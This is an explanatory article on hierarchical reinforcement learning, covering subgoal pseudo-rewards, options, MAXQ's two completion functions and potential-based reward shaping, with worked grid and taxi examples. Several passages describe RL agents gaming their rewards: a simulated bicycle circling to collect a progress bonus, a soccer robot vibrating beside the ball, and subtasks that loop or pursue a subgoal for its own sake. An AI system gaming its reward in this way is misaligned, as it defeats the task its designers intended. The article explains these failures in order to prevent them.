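# Subgoal rewards and option values in hierarchical reinforcement learning

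## What it means to reward an agent for a subgoal

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. For a chess program, it might be 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels. An upper level picks a subgoal, which is a state or condition to reach on the way to finishing the task, and a lower level picks the individual actions that lead there. A robot that fetches cups might have "reach the kitchen door" as one subgoal and "grasp the handle" as another.

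Designers of such agents often give the lower level a reward for reaching the subgoal. This reward comes from another part of the program and is usually called pseudo-reward, to distinguish it from the task reward (or extrinsic reward) that comes from the environment. Pseudo-reward can make learning much easier, since a robot can learn to reach doors long before it has fetched a cup. However, the lower level is then rewarded at every door it reaches, whether or not there is a cup behind it.

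### Values on a small grid

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. Three cells stand in a column, numbered here 1 to 3 from the top, with one exit above cell 1 and another below cell 3. The agent can move up or down. Entering the lower exit earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and entering either exit ends the attempt, called an episode. The cells and exits are the states, and the two moves are the actions. This is a Markov decision process (MDP) because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

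Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ are therefore worth r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ in total. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state onward. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always moving down, the rewards from cell 1 are 0, 0 and 1, so cell 1 is worth 0.81. Cell 2 is worth 0.9 and cell 3 is worth 1. Under a policy that tosses a coin at each step, cell 2 is worth only about 0.38, because the agent tends to take longer to leave and often leaves by the wrong exit.

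The values of neighbouring states constrain each other, and the Bellman equation expresses the constraint. For the best possible policy it reads:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) ]

In cell 2, moving up offers 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 and moving down offers 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The larger number is the value of the cell. The numbers inside the maximum are action values, written Q(s, a), and an agent that knows them all can act well by taking the largest in each row:

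| Cell | Value of moving up | Value of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the last move before the exit would have any value. With γ = 1, both moves from cell 2 would be worth 1, and reaching the exit sooner would not increase a move's value.

An agent usually has to learn this table from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, it stores an estimate of each action value (a cached value, which it can use without recalculating it). After every move, it shifts its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Murphy starts all the estimates at zero and lets each update replace the old number. After the first episode, the only nonzero estimate is 1, for moving down from cell 3. The second episode gives cell 2 its value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81.

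### Why long tasks with rare reward are hard

If the column is lengthened to 99 cells, an agent that starts in the top cell and moves at random will reach the rewarded exit in about one attempt out of a hundred, and it will learn nothing from the other 99 about where the reward is. This is the exploration problem, which is worst when reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Even if the agent goes straight down on every run after it first finds the exit, value moves back only one cell per run, so it doesn't reach the top cell until the ninety-ninth successful run. Working out which earlier choices deserve credit for a late reward is the credit assignment problem. Methods that pass reward back over several steps at once ease this second problem without any hierarchy, but they don't help the agent find the exit in the first place.

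Acting over longer stretches can help with both problems. It helps exploration by committing the agent to a direction. Dayan and Hinton point out in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* that when a high level estimates that the reward is in another region, it can send the agent straight there without making it search every corner on the way. On a 32-by-32 maze, their hierarchical system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on commands it could not yet carry out, but it later overtook Q-learning. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the gap does not mean much.

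The clearest demonstration for credit assignment is in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). It uses a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells, where each single move goes in the wrong direction one time in three. Sutton, Precup and Singh computed the value of every cell by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, starting from a goal in one of the hallways. With single moves, correct values spread by one cell per round, so most of the grid was still at zero after two rounds. They then replaced the moves with eight options, ready-made policies that each take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. With these options, the values spread room by room and covered the whole grid in two rounds.

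That goal suited the method because some of the courses of action end exactly there. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the agent could no longer solve the planning problem with hallway walks alone and needed single moves as well. Some policy made of single actions is always at least as good as the best hierarchical one, so the benefit of a hierarchy is speed, and a badly chosen hierarchy can rule out the best behaviour. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) adds that finding a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one. The effort tends to be worthwhile when the agent can reuse the pieces on many tasks, or when someone supplies the structure in advance.

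### Choices that last several steps

The ordinary Bellman equation discounts once per choice, so it gives the wrong value when a choice lasts several steps. Suppose the agent in cell 1 of the small grid chooses "move down until cell 3", which takes two steps and earns nothing on the way. If cell 3 is worth 1 and the discount is 0.9 per step, the choice is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, the same as the two moves taken singly. Discounting only once would give 0.9, and the agent would favour long choices just because their extra steps were not discounted.

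The general rule for a choice o that lasts k steps and ends in state s′ is:

Q(s, o) = expected value of [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × (best Q available in s′) ]

If the duration k is random, the expected discount is the average of γᵏ, which generally differs from γ raised to the average k. For example, with γ = 0.9, a choice that takes one or three steps with equal probability has an average discount of 0.8145, while using its mean length of two steps gives 0.81. Murphy describes a method that uses the mean length because such a model is easier to learn, though this introduces a small bias.

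A semi-Markov decision process is a decision problem whose choices take varying amounts of time. It is only "semi" Markov because, partway through a long choice, the current state alone doesn't determine what the agent will do next. A robot with its hand on a cup may be picking it up or putting it down, depending on which course of action it is running. The process is Markov only at the moments when one choice ends and the next begins. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP, together with any fixed set of such courses of action, forms a semi-Markov decision process, provided that the agent runs each one to its end before choosing again (call-and-return execution). The standard learning methods, with their guarantees, therefore carry over to the longer choices.

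### Three families, and what each pays for

Dayan and Hinton introduced the feudal design, the oldest of the three main designs. A manager sets tasks for a worker, which may in turn manage workers of its own, down to the lowest level, which moves through the environment. In their maze, the commands are the four compass directions, meaning "go to the next region that way", and a fifth that means "search for the goal inside this region". The worker is rewarded for carrying out the command, even if the command was a mistake. It gets no reward if it disobeys, even if it achieves the manager's goal. Dayan and Hinton call this rule reward hiding. Only the top level is rewarded for the task itself. One result was that their system learned routes between quarters of the maze that it did not need to reach the current goal.

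The second design is the options framework of Sutton and colleagues. An option is a course of action with three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which picks actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door, has the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and stops when the door is open. Single actions count as options that last one step. In the formula above, Q(s, o) is the option value, which is the discounted task reward the agent can expect from state s if it runs option o and chooses well afterwards.

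This definition does not include a reward for the option itself, so an agent can have options without any part of it receiving pseudo-reward. A programmer can write an option's policy by hand, as Sutton and colleagues did for the hallway walks. A designer can also train the policy on a pseudo-reward. Sutton and colleagues did this in a later experiment, where an option received +1 for ending in the target hallway and 0 for ending in the other hallway or anywhere else outside the room, added to any ordinary reward it collected on the way. Options can also be trained on the task reward alone. The option-critic, a method from 2017, does this by adjusting the options' policies and stopping points together to raise the return on the whole task. Klissarov and colleagues describe it as having no objective specific to any option, in which case the lower level receives only the environment's reward.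 The method still has trouble with sparse reward, and its options tend to shrink to single steps unless the designer adds a deliberation cost, which is a penalty for ending an option.

Goal-conditioned hierarchies, the third design, replace a fixed menu of commands with a goal that can be any point in some space. One worker network takes the current state and the goal as input and learns to reach whatever goal it receives, often with the help of a universal value function, which estimates value for every pairing of state and goal. In one common version, the manager sets a desired change of position g, and the worker's reward for moving from s to s′ is −‖s + g − s′‖, the negative of the remaining distance to the goal. If the worker starts at 2 on a line, the manager sets a change of +3, and the worker moves to 3, its reward is −2. Other versions reward the worker only when it reaches the goal.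 The boundaries between the families are loose. Klissarov and colleagues classify these systems as feudal methods, while Murphy treats goal-conditioned learning as a special case of options, with one option per goal. Murphy also notes that the approach is limited because some skills, such as driving in a circle, have no goal state.

### Instrumental and terminal value

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it leads to, from terminal value, which it has for itself. A train ticket normally has instrumental value. (Sutton and colleagues use the phrase "terminal subgoal value" for the +1 at the hallway, but there "terminal" only means that the +1 is given when the option terminates.) In reinforcement learning, reward roughly corresponds to terminal value, and the value function measures how much reward a state leads to. Entering cell 3 of the small grid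 gives no reward, so its value of 1 comes entirely from the exit below it.

Suppose a designer now adds a worker whose subtask ends at cell 3, and gives it a pseudo-reward of 0.9 on arrival there. The worker's own value function assigns 0.9 to cell 2 and 0.81 to cell 1. These match the task's values as long as reaching the exit is rewarded.

Then the lower exit stops giving a reward. An agent that learned only from the task reward will keep heading downward for a while, because its stored values are out of date. But each update now replaces a stored value with nine tenths of another stored value, or with zero, so with enough further experience they all shrink to zero. The worker's values do not change, because it still receives the reward it predicts for reaching cell 3. However long training continues, there is no prediction error to correct, and reaching cell 3 has become something like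 an end in itself for the worker.

The agent as a whole may still behave sensibly. A manager trained on the task reward will find that sending the worker to cell 3 earns no task reward, and it can learn to send the worker somewhere more useful. This safeguard fails if the manager cannot withdraw a command once the worker has started, and it is absent if the designer adds the subgoal reward to the main reward. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. The general failure is called decoupling, which means that the agent's pursuit of a subgoal no longer depends on whether the subgoal serves the task.

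## Choosing the reward for finishing a subtask

The pseudo-reward of 0.9 at cell 3 was easy to choose because the table already gave the value of every cell. A designer usually has to set the pseudo-reward before the agent has learned anything. A poor choice can train a worker to finish its subtask in a way that makes the rest of the task harder.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, works through this problem in detail. In MAXQ, a programmer breaks the task into subtasks, each with three parts:

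- a termination condition, which separates the states where the subtask can run from those where it ends;
- a set of allowed actions, which can be single moves or other subtasks;
- a pseudo-reward for each state in which the subtask can end.

The worker also receives the ordinary reward for each move, so the pseudo-reward only has to express how good each ending is. Dietterich typically uses 0 for endings that achieve the subgoal and a negative number for the rest.

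The running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another. Every action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. The top level calls two subtasks, Get and Put, and both of these call Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given marked square. Suppose the passenger is one move away and the destination is seven moves further on. With one action for the pickup and one for the drop-off, the trip costs 10, so the state is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in pieces:

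value of calling a subtask = reward while it runs + reward from its end until the parent finishes

For Get, the sum is −2 + 12 = 10. The −2 consists of −1 for the drive and −1 for the pickup. These sums exclude the pseudo-reward because it only helps the subtask learn its own policy, and the parent receives a separate estimate without it (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016, *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*).

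### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Dietterich defines two kinds of optimality for a policy learned with a given hierarchy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest cumulative reward among all policies consistent with the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask's decision problem. This problem has the subtask's states and allowed actions, the transition probabilities that result from the policies of the subtasks below it, and a reward equal to the task reward plus the subtask's pseudo-reward.

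Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best possible policy. In a harder version of the taxi task, the passenger sometimes changes destination just after the pickup, and a taxi that has to finish its current drive is slow to respond.

Recursive optimality is weaker because its definition considers the subtasks below but not the parent above. Murphy points out that the value of a MAXQ subtask, unlike an option value, covers only the time until the subtask ends. Later events can influence the subtask only through its pseudo-reward. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. There is no such proof for hierarchical optimality, and a small example below shows why.

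### Why designers accept the weaker standard

If a subtask's solution does not depend on its caller, every caller can use it. The taxi learns once how to drive to the red square, and both Get and Put can use that solution.

Such a subtask can also ignore much of the state. The taxi task has 500 states, from 25 taxi squares, 5 passenger positions (including inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. A full table for Navigate would need 8,000 values, one for each combination of state, target and move. But the passenger has no effect on how to drive to a given square, so 400 values are enough. The top level also needs fewer values. Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's starting square, so the reward still to come depends only on that square and the destination, which makes 16 combinations. This saving disappears under discounting, because the length of the drive then affects the result.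 The simplified hierarchy stores 632 values, compared with 14,000 for the full hierarchy and 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

In the version with the changeable passenger, the simplified hierarchy reached the best performance its structure allows after about 40,000 moves. Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level but eventually did better. Without the simplifications, MAXQ was slower than Q-learning. The memory savings also depend on the task. In a large maze designed by Parr, where every part of the state mattered, MAXQ needed 52,043 values and Q-learning fewer than 16,704, although MAXQ still learned about ten times faster.

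Recent work applies similar reasoning to the termination condition. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that when subgoals specify every aspect of a state, the resulting options work only in narrow regions, and the agent ends up with too many options to make progress on its task. Their algorithm instead defines each subgoal by a few relevant features. They report fast exploration in three image-based environments with sparse reward, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

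### Two rooms and two doors

Dietterich shows how the weaker standard can reduce total reward, using an example in which a robot starts in a left-hand room and must reach a goal in the room to the right. The robot can move north, south or east. Each move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The goal is 2 moves away once the robot is through the upper door and 6 moves away once it is through the lower door, so the values of these two endings are −2 and −6. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and its pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors.

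Take a robot that is 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper:

| Door | Moves to reach it | Value beyond it | Exit's total with pseudo-rewards of 0 | Total for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Upper | 5 | −2 | −5 | −7 |

Exit's best policy is to take the lower door, so the robot scores −9 when it could have scored −7. This policy is recursively optimal, since the policy in each room is the best one for that room's own reward. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy allows the robot to leave by the upper door. If the designer changes the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, Exit's totals become those in the last column, and the robot takes the upper door.

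The right pseudo-reward for an ending is therefore the value of what comes next. In this example, the robot has to use one of the doors, so only the difference between their pseudo-rewards affects its choice. Pseudo-rewards of 0 and −4 would work just as well, but with 0 and −1 the robot would still choose the lower door.

If a subtask can end in only one state, no pseudo-reward can change its best route. Dietterich thinks this is why earlier researchers had not noticed the problem. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) state more generally that a choice inside a subtask can be made without considering later reward if it doesn't affect the state in which the subtask ends. A taxi driving to a given square satisfies this condition, since it always ends there with everything else unchanged. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, the condition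 fails because a longer route leaves less fuel.

### Where the numbers can come from

A programmer who sets the pseudo-rewards by hand essentially has to guess the optimal value of every state where a subtask can end. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed a way to correct these guesses. As Dietterich describes it, their algorithm solves the subtasks using the initial guesses, computes the value of each end state under the resulting policy, uses these values as the new pseudo-rewards, and repeats.

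In the two-room example, the first round starts with zeros at both doors and produces values of −2 and −6 beyond them. In the second round, the robot goes to the upper door. One correction is enough because the values in the right room don't depend on how the robot leaves the left room. Where subtasks affect each other's end values, the method may need many rounds. Dietterich reports a proof that it converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the hierarchical problem must be solved again in every round, and the total work can be as much as solving the original task without a hierarchy.

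Dietterich also suggests making the correction during learning, each time a subtask ends:

new pseudo-reward = (1 − α) × old pseudo-reward + α × the parent's current value for the end state

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This works less well if the subtask ignores part of the state. Suppose the designer leaves out the goal's location to save memory, and the goal is near the upper door in half the episodes and at the mirror-image position near the lower door in the other half. Exit can then store only one number per door, and for both doors that number is −4, the average of −2 and −6. The robot again takes the nearest door, because Exit can't choose correctly without the goal's location.

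The designer can avoid this problem by writing several versions of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards and letting the parent learn which to call. If Exit has one version for each of the two doors, the parent can choose between them based on the goal's location, which the versions themselves ignore. Parr found a systematic way to construct a set of versions that can approximate the hierarchically optimal policy as closely as the designer likes. But the method requires solving a series of linear programs, and Dietterich considers it too inefficient.

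For the MAXQ experiments, Dietterich used a simpler rule, in which the programmer marks some endings as goals, with a pseudo-reward of 0, and gives all others a fixed penalty such as −100. Dietterich reports that this worked very well on the problems tested. In the two rooms, marking only the upper door as a goal would give totals of −5 for the upper door and −103 for the lower, so the robot would choose correctly. But a robot right beside the lower door would also go to the upper one, even if the upper door were 50 moves away. The true values favour the upper door only when it is less than 4 moves farther than the lower one.

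### Endings that satisfy the wrong condition

Marking the wrong endings as goals can stop the agent from finishing at all. Dietterich adds a fourth action, west, to the two-room example and lets the right room's subtask succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, which looks natural because it resembles the definition of Exit. A robot that has just come through the upper door is 2 moves from the goal and 1 move from the room it left. Both endings have a pseudo-reward of 0, so going back scores higher (−1) than going on to the goal (−2).

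The robot therefore goes back, Exit sends it forward again, and the two subtasks alternate forever. Each subtask follows the best policy for its own reward, and except in a few states near the goal, the top level cannot combine them to avoid the loop. Dietterich fixes this by counting only the goal itself as success. The correct end values would also have prevented the loop. The goal is 3 moves from the cell just inside the left room, so going back would have scored −1 − 3 = −4.

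A similar bug could occur in the maze with hallways and intersections, where one subtask is to leave a hallway by reaching an intersection. Unless the programmer specifies that it must be a different intersection from the one where the robot started, the robot learns to finish the subtask by taking one step backwards.

Some current systems have explicit rules for when a subtask earns a reward. *StructRL* (2026) describes a method for training robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The method rewards a completed subtask only once, and only if all its prerequisites are complete. The size of this reward depends on the pace of completion, while the reward for finishing the whole task is fixed. The once-only rule prevents the robot from collecting more reward by undoing a step and repeating it, but it doesn't correct a subtask whose definition of success is wrong.

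### Methods that count later reward

The step-backwards bug doesn't occur in Parr and Russell's own method, hierarchies of abstract machines. The programmer writes small controllers that fix most of the behaviour and leave certain choices open. The agent learns values for the open choices, treating the state of the environment and the position in the controllers as one combined state. Reward that arrives after a subroutine ends counts towards the choices made inside it, so returning to the old intersection has no advantage. Parr proved that this method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved the same for learning over a fixed set of options, where the agent only learns which option to start.

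The disadvantage is that a subtask must now distinguish all the situations in which later reward differs. If the goal in the right-hand room can move, the choices inside Exit must depend on where it is, and a solution learned for one goal location won't work for another. Dietterich prefers to start with subtasks that ignore their context, because the agent learns them much faster, and to let them depend on context where performance suffers. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the same limitation in MAXQ and notes that choosing again at every step can reduce it, although the agent still follows one path at a time through a fixed hierarchy.

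Marthi and colleagues found a way to keep some of both advantages. They divide the value of a choice into three parts:

Q = reward during the chosen action + reward until the subroutine ends + reward after it ends

For the robot in the left room, a move towards the lower door is worth −1 − 2 − 6 = −9, and a move towards the upper door is worth −1 − 4 − 2 = −7. MAXQ uses only the first two terms, plus any pseudo-reward the programmer has supplied. The third term is hard to learn directly because it covers everything that happens later. Marthi and colleagues instead have the parent work out a value for each possible end state every time it calls the subroutine, and pass these values down to serve as the pseudo-reward. The subroutine learns only how likely its choices are to lead to each end state.

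They tested the method on a taxi task with two passengers, who differ in generosity. The recursively optimal learner did slightly worse than the best policy because it too often took generous passengers to remote places, without accounting for how far the taxi would then be from its next customer. Dietterich warns that this gap can be much larger on other tasks.

### Keeping the task reward and adding a bonus

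In MAXQ, a programmer has already divided the current task into pieces. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which subtasks are worth learning for an agent that plans ahead and whose estimates of value will change. Their answer is the reward-respecting subtask, which keeps the task reward at every step and adds a stopping value at the end. The stopping value is the estimated task value of the final state plus a bonus for some feature of it:

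z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

Here v(s) is the estimated value of state s, computed as a weighted sum of features. The feature x might be 1 in a hallway and 0 elsewhere. Its current weight is w, and w̄ is one of the highest weights it has had. If the hallway's value is 0.2 now but was 0.9 earlier, the bonus is 0.7 and the stopping value is 0.9. The option ends when the stopping value is at least as high as the value of continuing.

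Sutton and colleagues deliberately add a bonus to the value of what comes next, although the two-room example seemed to show that the ideal pseudo-reward is exactly that value. Their options can stop anywhere or run to the end of the task, so without a bonus the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would add little. Dietterich's Exit doesn't have this problem because it must end at a door. The bonus prepares an option for times when its subgoal is worth more than it is now.

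The first experiment by Sutton and colleagues uses two rooms joined by a hallway, with a field of cells between the start and the hallway that each give a reward of −1 on entry. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. The best route goes around the field and has a value of about 0.84 from the start. They compared a reward-respecting option, trained with w̄ = 1, which also goes around the field, with a shortest-path option, trained to reach the hallway in the fewest steps, which goes straight through it. They gave a planner accurate models of the four single moves and one of these options. Compared with using the moves alone, the planner was much faster with the reward-respecting option but slower with the shortest-path option, perhaps because it had to consider an extra choice that was rarely useful.

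The size of the bonus turned out to matter. They tried four values of w̄:

| Bonus weight w̄ | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the penalties and, in the second room, heads more towards the goal than the hallway |
| 1 | Takes the long way around the penalties to the hallway |
| 10 | In between the behaviours for 1 and 100 |
| 100 | Takes the shortest path to the hallway, through the penalties |

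Discounting explains the last row. One extra step reduces a bonus of 1 by only 0.01, but it reduces a bonus of 100 by about 1, which is as much as a penalised cell subtracts. A large enough bonus can therefore make the worker behave almost as if there were no task reward, even though that reward is still part of the sum.

Sutton and colleagues then compared four kinds of options in a larger grid, similar to the four-room one from 1999 but with penalties. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and options from the option-critic. Eigenoptions are trained on a reward that depends only on how the environment's states connect. The option-critic came last even though it trains on the task reward, because its options were accurate only in the states that the agent usually visits, whereas the planner sampled states from the whole grid.

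These results favour reward-respecting subtasks, but both maps suit them because they contain penalties that a worker will run into if it ignores the task reward. The researchers also chose the hallways as subgoals by hand. In the larger grid, planning with single moves alone ended slightly ahead of planning with any kind of option. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this difference is meaningful, because they measured progress by the planner's own value estimates, some of which exceeded the highest possible value.

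Subtasks based on features have since become part of a larger design by Sutton called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that continually creates its own abstractions in five steps, from constructing features to planning. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that each feature would produce a subproblem, and each subproblem would produce an option, so programmers would not have to list the subtasks.

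### Options trained on rewards that ignore the task

Machado, who worked on reward-respecting subtasks, has also continued to develop eigenoptions, which make the opposite choice. Their pseudo-reward comes from the layout of the environment. An eigenvector of a matrix describing how states connect assigns a number e(s) to each state, and these numbers change gradually across the map. The worker's reward for moving from s to s′ is e(s′) − e(s), so the worker learns to travel towards states where e is high, whatever the task is.

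Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, trained options this way and then had the agent learn how much task reward each option leads to. In nearly all the four-room and nine-room layouts they tried, this beat both eigenoptions used only for exploration and options that lead to doorways. The only reward in these grids was 1 at the goal, so a worker that ignored the task reward could waste time but couldn't run into penalties. That probably explains much of the difference from Sutton and colleagues' results.

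There were still drawbacks. When Kotamreddy and Machado separated the effects on credit assignment and exploration, eigenoptions spread value faster at first but could keep the agent on poor routes for longer than doorway options did. When the agent had to discover its options while learning the task, a few runs went badly because the agent would get close to the goal and then another option would carry it away. With images as input, the advantage shrank to a small gain in the nine-room environment and disappeared in the four-room one.

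In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) apply the idea to much harder problems. They argue that when reward is very sparse, options based on the task reward have nothing to learn from. Their agent, Wayfarer, first learns features that change slowly as it moves around a game. It then trains one option to increase each feature and another to decrease it. A separate main network learns from task reward when to use these options and when to use single actions. On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer set the best results so far for agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with the largest gains on games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

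An option rewarded for changing a slow feature could receive reward without doing anything, because some slow features, such as a countdown timer, change on their own. Lintunen and Machado reduce this risk by learning the features from the parts of the image that the agent's actions affect. The main network, which learns from task reward alone, can also learn to avoid such an option. In practice, Wayfarer seems to favour options at the edge of the territory it knows and single actions once a region is familiar.

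## Keeping subgoal rewards out of the main value function

A manager should choose between subtasks by how much task reward each one leads to. If a subtask's pseudo-reward gets into the values the manager compares, the manager will favour that subtask even when choosing it makes the whole task take longer.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging point, each move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The robot can go straight there in 4 moves, or it can call a subtask that takes it to a doorway in 3 moves and then reach the charging point in 2 more. The designer has set a pseudo-reward of 10 for reaching the doorway.

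| Route | True value | Value with the leaked bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | −4 |
| Through the doorway | −3 − 2 = −5 | −3 + 10 − 2 = +5 |

The direct route is better, but a manager whose value table includes the leaked bonus chooses the doorway. Any level above the manager that uses this value will estimate the trip's return as 5, when it is actually −5.

A leak doesn't always change the agent's behaviour. If every route calls the subtask exactly once, the bonus adds 10 to every route and their ranking stays the same. But if the robot can repeat the subtask, it may never finish. Stepping out of the doorway and back in loses 2 and appears to earn 10, for an apparent gain of 8 each time. Penalties can leak as well. Under Dietterich's simple rule of −100 for endings that miss the goal, a subtask that fails one time in ten through bad luck would look 10 worse than it is, and the manager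 might avoid it even when it is the best choice.

### Two completion functions in MAXQ-Q

Dietterich's first learning algorithm for MAXQ works only when all pseudo-rewards are zero. Adding pseudo-rewards to its updates would change the task's reward function and, as Dietterich puts it, "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy. The full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, avoids this by learning two completion functions for each subtask, one with its pseudo-reward and one without.

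When subtask i chooses action a in state s, the two-part sum from the taxi example is V(a, s) + C(i, s, a). V(a, s) is the task reward while a runs, and the completion function C(i, s, a) is the task reward after a finishes, until subtask i ends. The other completion function, C̃, also includes the pseudo-reward of subtask i.

Each time an action a ends in a new state s′ after N steps, the subtask does three things:

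1. It finds the best next action a\*, which is the one with the largest C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′).
2. It updates the function with the pseudo-reward R̃:
   C̃(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C̃(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [ R̃(s′) + C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′) ]
3. It updates the function without the pseudo-reward, using the same a\*:
   C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [ C(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′) ]

The pseudo-reward is zero unless s′ ends the subtask. When s′ does end it, there is no next action, so the other terms in the brackets are zero. (Dietterich's printed pseudocode has V(a\*, s) in the first update, apparently a slip for V(a\*, s′).)

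In the doorway subtask, the two functions settle at these values for a move towards the doorway:

| Moves left before this one | C̃, used by the subtask | C, used by the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 + 10 = 8 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The subtask uses the middle column to pick its moves. The parent uses the last column, where the starting position has a value of −1 − 2 = −3. It adds −2 for the rest of the trip, gets −5, and chooses the direct route.

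The second update has to use a\* because C should measure the behaviour that the subtask follows, which C̃ determines. Dietterich compares the update of C̃ to Q-learning, which assumes the agent takes the best next action, and the update of C to SARSA, a related method that uses the action the agent actually chooses next.

The two-room example shows what would go wrong otherwise. Suppose Exit has the correct pseudo-rewards, −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower, and the robot is 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower. Exit takes the upper door, and the whole trip takes 7 moves. If C used its own best action, which ignores the pseudo-rewards, it would learn a value of −3 for Exit, based on walking to the nearer door. The parent has learned that Exit ends at the upper door with 2 moves to go, so its estimate of the total would be −5. No route can achieve this, because it combines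 the short walk to the lower door with the short walk from the upper one. If the parent also had a 6-move route, it would reject that route for the 7-move one.

MAXQ-Q's separation doesn't improve a badly chosen pseudo-reward. A worker with a pseudo-reward of zero at both doors will still take the lower door. The parent will at least have an accurate estimate of how much reward this loses, and it can call another subtask if the hierarchy offers one.

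### Bonuses that cancel out

Many agents learn a single value function from a single reward signal, so a designer who wants to reward progress has to add a bonus to the task reward. This is called reward shaping, and some early attempts went wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot that learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, a case similar to Murphy's example of a bonus for touching the ball.

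In both cases, the agent could return to where it started with a profit. The bicycle earned a bonus on the half of the circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

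F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a matching charge. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes. Every action value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

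Suppose the doorway has a potential of 10, all other states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. Entering the doorway now adds 10 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. The route through the doorway is worth −5 again, and stepping in and out adds no net reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary in a certain sense. Any other kind of added reward can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Their guarantee depends on several conditions:

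- The potential depends only on the state. Later work allows it to change over time, but Forbes and colleagues report that a 2015 method for converting arbitrary bonuses into this form turned out to protect only the first action of an episode.
- The bonus uses the same discount factor as the task. If γ = 0.9 and the designer leaves it out of the formula, entering the doorway earns 10 and leaving one step later costs only 9 after discounting, so each visit makes a profit of 1.
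- The potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the sum, and the agent can increase its total by ending the episode in a state with high potential.

Ng and colleagues suggested that the optimal value of each state is an especially good potential. With this potential, moving down from cell 2 on the three-cell grid earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while moving up earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17. The agent can identify the better move without waiting for the reward at the exit.

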